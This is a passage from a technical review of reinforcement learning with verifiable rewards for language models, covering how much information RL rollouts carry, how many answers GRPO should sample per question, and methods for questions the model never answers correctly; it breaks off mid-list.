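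To check the figure of 3 bits, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, that is 3 bits of capacity per token. This is probably too high. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce GPT-4's capacity to 0.2 bits per token. The gap between pre-training and RL would still be enormous.

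Thinking Machines also proves the limit for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The model wrote the rollout without seeing the reward, so that gradient carries no new information about what the checker rewards, and any such information must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂(B) bits, regardless of the rollout's length or the model's size. The limit doesn't apply to all RL, and an algorithm that also trained the model to predict what its environment will do next could learn more from each rollout. Partial credit would raise the limit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

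By this count, the 5.3 million rollouts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. According to Thinking Machines, a typical loss for language-model data is one bit per token. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train R1-Zero's base model contained nearly three million times as much information. Yet the RL run produced the model's large gain on AIME 2024.

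A constant handicap, even a millionfold one, also doesn't mean that RL improves more slowly as developers scale it up. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve of performance against the base-10 logarithm of compute moves four units to the right but keeps the same slope. The curve flattens only if the handicap grows during training, and Ord accepts this correction. Longer rollouts could make it grow. R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, that halves the slope. Rewards also carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%, but harder questions can offset that.

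### Millidge's reply: fewer bits, all about the task

Ord acknowledges that bits differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this point to reply to both arguments. Pre-training uses its bits to predict every token, but few of those tokens determine whether an answer is correct, whereas the RL reward depends only on correctness. Millidge describes RL as having a small amount of information with a high signal-to-noise ratio, while in pre-training the same signal is buried under everything else the model is learning to predict.

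Millidge starts from two observations, based on general experience and presented without data. RL often produces large gains within about ten steps, which pre-training never does. RL also works better than repeatedly applying SFT to a model's own successful answers, although SFT computes a loss on every token. Part of Millidge's explanation, which Millidge labels speculative, is that pre-training stalls where noise hides any finer improvement, and that RL's cleaner signal lets the model improve further on one kind of task. Millidge compares this to the sudden drop in loss when developers lower the learning rate late in pre-training, which also reduces the effect of noise.

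The SFT observation is weaker support than it seems. A model's own text contains nothing new to it, and the average SFT gradient on its unfiltered answers is exactly zero. Only selecting the correct answers adds information, and that is the same right-or-wrong signal that RL uses. In Davis and Recht's analysis, SFT on freshly sampled correct answers follows the plain policy gradient. If repeated SFT does worse, it may be because the samples are out of date or because it ignores wrong answers. Unfiltered samples still add noise. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, SFT on Qwen3-32B's own answers made the model worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

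Millidge agrees with Patel that RL can't teach a model language from scratch. RL works when the base model is only a few bits away from success, and mid-training helps by raising the pass rate, which shortens that distance. For a single question with pass rate p, a natural way to define the distance is to compare the model's original distribution over answers with a new one that keeps only the correct answers, rescaled so that their probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence between the new distribution and the original is exactly log₂(1/p) bits. A question with a pass rate of 25% is 2 bits away, and one with a pass rate of 0.001% is 16.6 bits away. A correct answer takes 1/p attempts to find on average, so each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts.

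Ord instead attributes RL's success to its narrower focus. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, while RL makes a model very good at the tasks its developers chose. Millidge's account also predicts that a model's abilities will be uneven in this way, so finding such unevenness doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How small can the update be?

If RL only has to supply a few bits of relevant information, a very small change to the network should be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made much the same signal-and-noise argument five months before Millidge and tested it. They let training change a model's weights only along fixed random directions, with a few trained numbers setting how far to move. All the layers can share these numbers, so the update can be as small as one parameter.

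Morris and colleagues used GRPO to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. The signal-to-noise account predicts this gap, but the SFT runs imitated solutions that the model hadn't written, so the two methods differed in the source of the text as well as the kind of signal. Some of the gain may also come from format, since the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without this training in another of the paper's comparisons, which takes its baseline from earlier work. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

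How much such a small update helps depends heavily on the base model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, applied GRPO to several model families. Training four parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 6.9 points, about a quarter of the 28.5-point gain from training 81 million. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. Qwen's pre-training included data chosen to improve its mathematics, so it may have started closer to solving the problems. The random directions may also have happened to suit Qwen better.

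Kulkarni and colleagues then replaced GRPO with a search that tries out values for the few parameters and scores each on a batch of problems. Averaged over the four families, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, compared with the 101,000 that GRPO had used. By the one-bit limit, 2,000 answers provide at most 2,000 bits about the task. But the gains were small: on GSM8K, the search gained 2.6 points and GRPO gained 1.1. The search also had an advantage because it directly optimised accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token, as it does in the test, whereas GRPO has to train on random samples.

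Even random changes can help a well-trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise improved task scores more often in larger models. They also generated thousands of noisy copies, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting, which mostly matched or beat GRPO for the same training compute. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes only about 400 bits. But the method runs 50 models for every answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, also found that adding random biases to a frozen model's output scores worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The gains can therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting, so they don't show that a better model's weights are close to the original ones.

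*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides better evidence that the change RL makes to a model is small. They trained a teacher model with RL, then transferred what it had learned into a tiny update like the one Morris and colleagues used. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the tiny version kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, the transfer earned about 10% more reward than running RL on the tiny update directly, so a change can be short to describe but still hard to find from sparse rewards.

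The transfer method, on-policy distillation, also directly tests how much denser feedback helps. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. As Patel and Ord would expect, more bits per rollout clearly speed up learning when they all concern the task. But part of the saving came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches, and even the full saving is far smaller than the factor of thousands that counting tokens would suggest. Distillation also needs a teacher that has already been trained. Thinking Machines concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for a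 good strategy, which takes far fewer steps to teach once RL has found it.

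## How many answers should be sampled for each question?

With n rollouts and a pass rate of p, all the answers in a GRPO group are correct with probability p^n, and all are wrong with probability (1−p)^n. Every other group contains both right and wrong answers, so

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^n − (1−p)^n

Only mixed groups contribute to the update from rewards, and larger groups are more likely to be mixed:

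| Pass rate p | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When the pass rate p is small, a group needs about 3/p answers to have a 95% chance of containing both right and wrong ones. That is about 300 answers for a pass rate of 1%. A pass rate of 99% needs just as many, because swapping right and wrong doesn't change the chance of a mixed group. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that most groups of eight were all right or all wrong, and proposed sampling more answers for some questions than for others.

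Larger groups have a price. If each update uses B questions and training lasts for M updates, the total number of rollouts is

C = B × n × M

For a fixed C, doubling n means halving the number of questions per update or the number of updates. Suppose a developer can generate 512 rollouts on questions with a pass rate of 1%. Sixty-four groups of 8 would give 4.9 mixed groups on average, eight groups of 64 would give 3.8, and a single group of 512 would almost certainly be mixed. The expected number of correct answers is 5.1 in every case, but larger groups concentrate them on fewer questions.

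Larger groups make the average reward a better estimate of the pass rate and give a rare success more weight. A lone correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Experiments are needed to tell whether these benefits outweigh having fewer questions or updates.

### The largest sweep of group sizes

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to study this trade-off in three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct). In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 on either an easy set of 6,000 questions (initial pass rates of 30% to 60%) or a hard set of 5,000 (at most one success in 16 attempts).

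They tried group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and batches of 32 to 1,024 questions. Hardware limited each update to 65,536 rollouts on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set, so a group size of 2,048 was possible only with 32 easy questions per update, and hard questions could have at most 512 rollouts each. They also raised the learning rate (the step size) in proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts per update. With large batches, training was slow if the learning rate stayed constant and unstable if it grew in direct proportion to the batch.

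For each group size, they plotted average accuracy on 300 held-out questions against the number of rollouts used so far, fitted an S-shaped curve, and noted which curve was highest at each rollout budget. Small groups improved faster at first but levelled off sooner than large ones, so the best group size rose with the budget. With 32 easy questions per update, it stopped rising at 512, and larger groups were never better. On the hard set, it stopped rising at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with lower average accuracy than smaller groups.

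Measuring the budget in tokens instead of rollouts gave almost the same curve. The trend also appeared with PPO, which doesn't use the group's average as its baseline, and with CISPO, a variant that clips updates differently.

The best n must eventually level off because more rollouts per question add no new questions. When the team cut the easy training set from 6,000 questions to 500, the best n peaked at 256, and training with groups of 512 led to overfitting. At high budgets, the other two models also did better with larger groups than with groups of 8, but their best sizes differed. On easy questions, their held-out accuracy levelled off or fell at n = 128. The figure of 512 is therefore specific to one model and one set of questions.

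The number of questions per update (B) mattered less than the number of answers sampled for each question (n). Changing n moved the held-out score by 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, compared with 1.9% and 2.2% for changing B. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing n to suit the budget, using the smallest B that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates. If hardware fixes the number of rollouts per update, they advise using more questions for a short run and more answers per question for a long one, although this pattern was irregular on the hard set.

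### Why hard questions can favour smaller groups

Hard questions need larger groups to produce mixed rewards, so it is odd that the best n was lower on the hard set. The reason lies partly in the measure of success. Take two questions and suppose that training raises the pass rate of each by 0.25:

| Change in pass rate | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in pass@4 | Gain in the chance that all four answers are correct |
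|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.004 |
| From 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Average accuracy counts the two changes equally. Pass@4 measures coverage, so it rises much more when the model begins to solve a question it couldn't solve before. The chance that all four answers are correct measures reliability, so it rises more when the model improves on a question it can already solve.

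Cheng and colleagues found that on the hard set, larger groups gave the highest pass@4, while smaller groups gave the highest reliability. The reverse was true on the easy set, because even a small group nearly always contains a correct answer and training only has to make the model reliable. On questions that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, larger groups kept raising pass@4, but reliability peaked at n = 64 and average accuracy fell as groups grew.

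Their explanation is that large groups waste rollouts on questions the model can't solve, while small groups let training concentrate on questions that already give a signal. But if questions are picked at random, the same share of rollouts goes to unsolvable questions whatever the group size. Small groups instead allow more updates. Each success on a question makes the next one more likely, so many small updates can raise the average quickly even if performance on other questions doesn't improve.

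*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar link between group size and coverage after training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers. Going from 4 to 16 raised pass@1 by only 0.37 points, from 46.51% to 46.88%, but raised pass@32 by 1.93 points, from 73.17% to 75.10%. Each group size was tested in a single run, and the run with groups of 16 used four times as many rollouts as the run with groups of 4. A developer might have gained more by using the extra rollouts for more updates.

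### How larger groups reduce interference between questions

If there were only one question, theory would favour small groups and many updates. Cheng and colleagues consider a model with a separate parameter for every possible answer to one question. After M updates, the gap between its accuracy and the best possible accuracy is at most about

a/(nM) + b/M

where a and b are constants. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, nM, while the second shrinks only with more updates. For a fixed total, a developer should therefore keep n small, which is the opposite of what the experiments found at large budgets.

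Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where an update that helps with one question makes the model worse at another. They compared training with groups of 8 and 128 answers for the same number of rollouts. With groups of 8, the pass rates of many easy questions rose to nearly 1, while others that the model used to solve fairly often fell to nearly 0. Groups of 128 gave a more even spread of pass rates. On the hard set, groups of 8 raised some pass rates a lot but left many at zero, while groups of 128 left fewer at zero.

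A question with a pass rate of 5% shows how group size could cause this. A group of 8 answers has no correct answer 66% of the time. When that happens, the question contributes nothing to the update, and the other questions in the batch alone determine how the shared parameters change. A group of 128 has no correct answer only 0.1% of the time, so the question nearly always contributes to the update.

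This can't be the whole explanation, since a batch of 32 leaves out more than 99% of the 6,000 easy questions. Larger groups may protect the rest by making each update less noisy, so that fewer random changes damage what the model can already do. Some of the polarisation may also come from extra training. For the same number of rollouts, groups of 8 allow 16 times as many updates. The team's square-root rule makes each step a quarter as large, so the steps add up to four times the total length.

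Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that questions interfere with one another. Training only on questions that the model had failed in all 128 attempts made it much worse at easier questions. When easy questions made up half of the training set, most of this decline disappeared, but performance on the hard questions dropped slightly.

The team also tested whether larger groups help simply because their average reward is a more accurate baseline. They sampled 256 answers per question and used all of them to calculate the average, but updated the model on a random 64. This did no better than sampling only 64, and worse than updating on all 256, so a more accurate baseline doesn't explain the benefit. Cheng and colleagues credit broader exploration, but updating on 256 answers is also less noisy than updating on 64, and this test doesn't separate the two explanations.

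### Very large groups and unsampled answers

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for using large groups that applies even to a single question. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the correct answers in a group takes probability away from other answers, including correct ones that the model didn't sample.

Their theory covers one update to a single choice among many tokens, some correct and some wrong. They split the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. Raising the sampled correct tokens never reduces the total, and neither does lowering the sampled wrong ones. The third part comes from unsampled tokens and can be positive or negative. For example, when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update pushes all unsampled tokens down. This does harm if the unsampled correct probability is concentrated in a few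 likely tokens.

This third part shrinks as groups grow. For a token with probability q, its expected size depends on

q²(1−q)^n

because (1−q)^n is the chance that none of the n samples picks that token. For q = 0.01, going from 16 samples to 512 reduces the expression nearly 150 times. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, the losses among correct tokens disappeared once n was large enough.

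The theory is harder to apply to whole solutions. Any one rollout of several thousand tokens is so improbable that even 512 samples miss almost every possible correct solution. The theory may describe the choice between a handful of approaches to a problem better than the choice between complete texts.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps with groups of 16 answers per question. They continued training it with groups of either 16 or 512. One of the tests was Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems.

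| | Added steps | Rollouts | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| n = 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| n = 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| n = 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

For a similar number of rollouts, the larger groups scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on Reasoning Gym, and they were still improving when the run ended. In a separate comparison on more than 10,000 test problems, after about 140 hours of training for each setting, the advantage was 0.33 percentage points, which is statistically clear but small.

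Some of the benefit comes from efficiency. With groups of 512, 62% of rollouts belonged to mixed groups, compared with 41% for groups of 16. Liu and colleagues also measured almost twice as many rollouts per second during sampling with the larger groups, because generating many answers to one question keeps the processors busier and the processing of the question can be reused. The difference over the whole run was smaller, at 47% more rollouts per hour, calculated from the rollouts and hours in the table.

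The experiment doesn't isolate group size, however. The n = 16 runs used 512 questions per step and the n = 512 runs used 128, so each step with the larger groups had eight times as many useful rollouts. Bigger, less noisy updates might help a model that has levelled off, whatever the group size. Training with 16 answers to each of 4,096 questions would have tested this. Liu and colleagues also tried no group sizes between 16 and 512, so a much smaller increase might have worked as well.

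### Small groups that reach the same peak

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 answers and found less reason to use large groups. They were interested in weak models from early in pre-training, which rarely produce correct answers. To imitate this with a single 1-billion-parameter model, they sampled 64 answers to each of many school mathematics questions. They put questions with at least 16 correct answers in an easy set and those with at most 8 in a hard set. They then trained on 10,000 questions from each set until accuracy stopped improving, and tested the models on GSM8K.

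Groups of 5 and groups of 64 reached similar peaks in pass@1 and pass@8 on both sets. Groups of 64 reached them after fewer questions, but groups of 5 usually needed far fewer FLOPs, especially on the hard set when measured by pass@8. This gap narrowed late in training, and in some comparisons groups of 64 matched or overtook groups of 5.

Cheng and colleagues also found that small groups did best at low budgets, but in their runs small groups levelled off at a lower accuracy than large ones instead of reaching a similar peak. This difference may be partly because Bansal and colleagues used a less extreme hard set. It included questions with pass rates up to 12.5%, at which about half of all groups of 5 contain both correct and incorrect answers. They also tested on all of GSM8K, so a model could score well by learning from the easier part of the hard set.

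In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per question. The models learned most from a given number of questions with groups of 32. For a given number of FLOPs, small groups were better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger sweep. Tan, Geng and colleagues didn't test groups larger than 32, so their results can't show where the best n levels off.

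Other results suggest that the benefits shrink quickly once groups are big enough to contain both right and wrong answers fairly often. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search engine, cutting the group size from 5 to 3 lowered the score by 0.9 points. Raising it to 8 added only 0.1 points and took 46% more time. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports GSM8K accuracy of 52.8% for groups of 8, 54.2% for 16, 54.8% for 32 and 55.3% for 128. The 2.5-point gain from 8 to 128 is smaller than the standard error of a single run, which the paper puts at around 4 points.

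### A best group size that doesn't depend on the budget

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the best group size from statistics. They show that GRPO's gradient, without the division by the standard deviation, is an average over all pairs of rollouts in a group. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. Each pair contributes

½ × (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x)) × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

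where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two rewards. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, so all the learning comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones.

The theory of U-statistics then gives the expected squared error of the gradient. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined the formula to

error = c₁/B + c₂/(Bn) + c₃/(Bn(n−1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from question to question, c₂ measures the noise from sampling only some of the possible answers, and c₃ measures the extra noise from estimating the pass rate from a few rollouts.

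Suppose that each update uses a fixed number of rollouts, R = Bn. Replacing B with R/n turns the error into

c₁n/R + c₂/R + c₃/(R(n−1))

Larger groups increase the first term, because the update covers fewer questions, and reduce the last one. The error is lowest at

n* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

The number of rollouts R divides every term equally, so it doesn't affect the best group size n. For example, if c₃ is 961 times c₁, the best group size is 32 whether the update uses a thousand rollouts or a million.

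Zhou and colleagues extend this result to whole training runs, but they need the strong assumption that the gradient is large whenever the model is far from its best performance. The one-parameter model violates this assumption when p is almost zero, because performance is then near its worst but the gradient p(1−p) is also almost zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rarely solved questions for which group size matters most.

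They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per update and groups of 4 to 128, repeating each run five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from 300 to 800 updates, though not at 200, and most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 rollouts per update. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts and 128 with 4,096. They suspect that the increase to 128 reflects the limited number of training questions, which the theory ignores. It could also be chance, because they ran each setting only once and the best and worst group sizes with 4,096 rollouts differed by less than one point.

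The formula for n* doesn't depend on the budget, but its value can change during training because c₁ and c₃ change as the model learns. Gong and colleagues measured the gradient error at several checkpoints on four datasets and found that the best n varied with both the dataset and the stage of training. They built a method that pauses training about every 50 updates, samples extra answers to estimate the constants, and chooses a new n. It avoids very large groups when the estimate of c₁ is uncertain, because a value close to zero would make n* extremely large.

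They trained Qwen3-8B with this method and with fixed group sizes, then averaged accuracy over ten mathematics benchmarks:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40.81% | 43.68% | 44.20% | 41.39% | 44.47% | 45.14% |

The adaptive method scored highest, 0.67 points above groups of 64. But groups of 32 scored about three points below groups of both 16 and 64, which no theory of group size predicts. If that dip is noise, the adaptive method's lead could be noise too. Better evidence comes from smaller models trained on GSM8K and synthetic puzzles, where the adaptive method generally had the highest average accuracy over five runs. It increased training time by 7% to 10%.

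### Is the best group size fixed, or does it grow with compute?

The studies disagree partly because they hold different things fixed:

| | Group sizes | What competes with larger groups | Best group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 to 2,048 | Mainly the number of updates | Grows with the budget, then levels off |
| Tan and colleagues | 4 to 32 | The number of updates | Grows with the budget |
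| Bansal and colleagues | 5 and 64 | The number of updates | Similar peaks, but 5 is cheaper |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 and 512 | Questions per update and the number of updates | 512 after a long run with 16 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 to 128 | Questions per update | Fixed in theory, 32 to 128 in tests |

Zhou and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts within each update. In their main sweep, Cheng and colleagues instead use 32 questions per update, so sampling more answers per question makes each update larger and leaves fewer updates.

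With B fixed, the formula from Zhou and colleagues can explain much of the sweep. They prove that, with a constant learning rate, the remaining gap in performance is at most the sum of two parts. One shrinks with every update, and the other is proportional to the gradient error. The first part dominates early in training, so a developer should use small groups, which allow more updates for the same compute. Later the gradient error matters more, and with 32 questions per update the only way to reduce it is to sample more answers to each, so the best n grows with the budget. Eventually the error approaches c₁/32, which depends only on the number of questions. Sampling more answers then stops helping, and the best n levels off, as it did in the experiments.

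This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Cheng and colleagues also ran a sweep in which B, n and M could all vary. If the theory were complete, the best use of a larger budget would have been more questions and more updates, with n unchanged. Instead, the best n grew with the budget, and the number of questions made little difference. Interference could explain this. So could the division by the standard deviation, which the theory leaves out and which gives rare successes more weight in larger groups. n* may also rise as the model learns, so that longer runs favour a larger n on average. Gong and colleagues leave open how to divide a total budget between bigger updates and more of them.

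Learning rates may also have biased some of the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues changed the group size but kept their other settings constant. The square-root rule would have given groups of 64 a learning rate 3.6 times that of groups of 5, so keeping the rate constant may have slowed the large groups unnecessarily. But Tan and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, and the best n still grew with compute in their runs.

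The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence for a fixed value because it covers a much wider range of group sizes and comes from two independent studies. The tests of a fixed value mostly compare accuracies too close to tell apart, so on a modest budget, choosing 16, 32 or 64 answers per question makes little measurable difference to pass@1. Groups of several hundred have helped mainly in long runs and in coverage of hard questions. Those experiments started from models that had already had instruction tuning or thousands of RL steps, so they don't show that large groups would help a base model early in pre-training, when correct answers may be too rare for even a group of 512 to contain one.

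## What can be done when every sampled answer is wrong?

Sampling more answers is not a practical solution for the hardest questions. At a pass rate of one in a million, only about one in every 2,000 groups of 512 answers contains a correct one. Many questions get no correct answers in a group of ordinary size. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and it solved fewer than half of them. A developer can search for the rare correct answers more efficiently, change the questions, or give the model help.

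### Spending rollouts unevenly

The algorithm in *DAPO* (2025) discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. It reached the same performance faster than training without this filter. But the filter doesn't help the model learn from the hard questions it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when every question gets the same number of rollouts, the hardest ones are almost always discarded, which narrows training to questions of medium difficulty.

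The discarded rollouts also take compute. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, proposed a cheaper filter called Pilot-Commit. It samples a few answers to each question and completes the group only if between 12.5% and 75% of them are correct. They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 128 questions per update and groups of 64. DAPO and Pilot-Commit each screened 384 questions to find those 128. The target was an average accuracy of 47.3% on mathematics benchmarks:

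| | Rollouts per update | Updates to reach the target | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 × 64 = 8,192 | 190 | 1.56 million |
| DAPO | 384 × 64 = 24,576 | 110 | 2.70 million |
| Pilot-Commit | 384 × 16 + 128 × 48 = 12,288 | 85 | 1.04 million |

With its filter, DAPO needed fewer updates than GRPO but many more rollouts. Pilot-Commit used a third fewer rollouts than GRPO. With groups of 16, where the pilot takes half of each group, it saved less, and at two of the four model sizes it needed about as many rollouts as GRPO.

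Pilot-Commit saves compute by temporarily skipping hard questions. A question needs two correct answers out of 16 to pass the pilot, so one that the model answers correctly 1% of the time fails the pilot 99% of the time. A question that fails is tried again on the next pass through the data, when the model may have improved by training on other questions. In a run of 1,000 updates, Pilot-Commit went through its questions about six times and GRPO one and a half times.

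The method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, called SARA, checks a group while sampling is still under way. If all pass rates are equally likely beforehand, a group of n answers that starts with m wrong ones in a row will end up mixed with probability

(n − m)/(n + 1)

For a group of eight, this probability is 44% after four failures and 11% after seven. SARA drops the question once it falls below a threshold. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SARA used 490,000 rollouts, compared with 630,000 for DAPO's filter, and had slightly lower average accuracy (53.3% against 54.0%). But a rival method that predicts each question's difficulty from earlier results scored 53.1% with only 150,000 rollouts, so most of the saving may be available before any sampling starts. These were small runs on a single GPU.

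Unlike Pilot-Commit, the method of Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* gives hard questions more rollouts. It keeps a running estimate of each question's pass rate and uses a precomputed table to choose which question in the batch gets the next rollout. The total number of rollouts is the same as in GRPO. After training on MATH, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 42.6% under GRPO, while Qwen2-Math-1.5B gained only 1.2 points. The team tried six definitions of a useful batch and kept the one with the best test results overall. The other five gave Llama between 44.0% and 47.6%, so part of its six-point gain may come from using test results to choose the definition.

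In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) also moved rollouts towards harder questions, with an average of four rollouts per question. Across three Qwen3 base models, pass@8 was about 10% higher than with GRPO.

Pilot-Commit skips the questions that the other two methods give more rollouts, yet all three beat GRPO. Group size probably explains this. When the usual group is four answers, a pass rate of 10% already counts as hard, and going from 4 rollouts to 12 raises the chance of at least one success from 34% to 72%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the same increase raises that chance only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Reallocating rollouts therefore helps when the pass rate is low, but hardly at all when it is this close to zero.

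### Giving hard questions more weight

A developer can also give more weight to each rare success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantage of correct answers to hard questions that survive DAPO's filter. A second method from Panaganti and colleagues multiplies the advantages for questions at the difficulty levels where the model is doing worst, and it raised pass@8 by 10.6% relative to GRPO. Neither method helps when every answer in a group is wrong, because every advantage is then zero and stays zero when multiplied.

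*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) uses groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. One of its weightings gives the same advantages as MaxRL, except that a wrong answer still gets −1 when the whole group is wrong. The update then lowers the probability of all the sampled answers, which raises the probability of everything the model didn't sample, including the correct answers.

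On average this push is in the right direction, but it is weak. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the signal at low pass rates is proportional to n − 1 if all-wrong groups are ignored and to n if they count. With groups of 16, counting them strengthens the signal by one fifteenth, the same gain as from sampling one more answer per question. But every all-wrong group also adds a full-sized, mostly random change to the update.

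Heckel and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles, where it started at 2.5% accuracy. Their asymmetric weightings reached about 80%, while GRPO and two other symmetric weightings levelled off around 74%. Setting the advantages of all-wrong groups to zero made training less stable and lowered the final score, though the score still beat GRPO's. Using the all-wrong groups helped more than the average signal would suggest, perhaps because lowering the probability of wrong answers that a model keeps repeating leaves its answers more varied.

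The new weights helped the model keep improving on the difficult puzzles that remained after the first 150 to 200 updates. Until then, all the methods performed about equally. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1-8B started at 1.3%, and nearly every group contained only wrong answers. The team had to ignore these groups for the first 50 to 100 updates because they dominated the gradient, and the eventual gain over GRPO was slight. The weighting made no notable difference on two models that had already been through SFT.

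Qu and colleagues tested other changes to the objective on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. A bonus for randomness made the model's output increasingly random without solving more problems. Loosening GRPO's clipping to give rare successes more effect had the same result. Training directly for pass@k solved fewer problems than ordinary RL, and the result got worse as k grew. The gradient of pass@k is the gradient of the pass rate p multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1), so estimating it also requires some correct answers.

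### Adding easier questions

If hard questions give no reward, easier questions might teach the skills that the hard ones require. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on an artificial task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, whose branches run outwards from a central point, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path.

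They first tried four algorithms on this task alone, and all four stayed at zero:

- Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had no mixed groups to learn from.
- VinePPO scores each step of an answer by sampling continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. No continuation ever succeeded, so every step scored zero.
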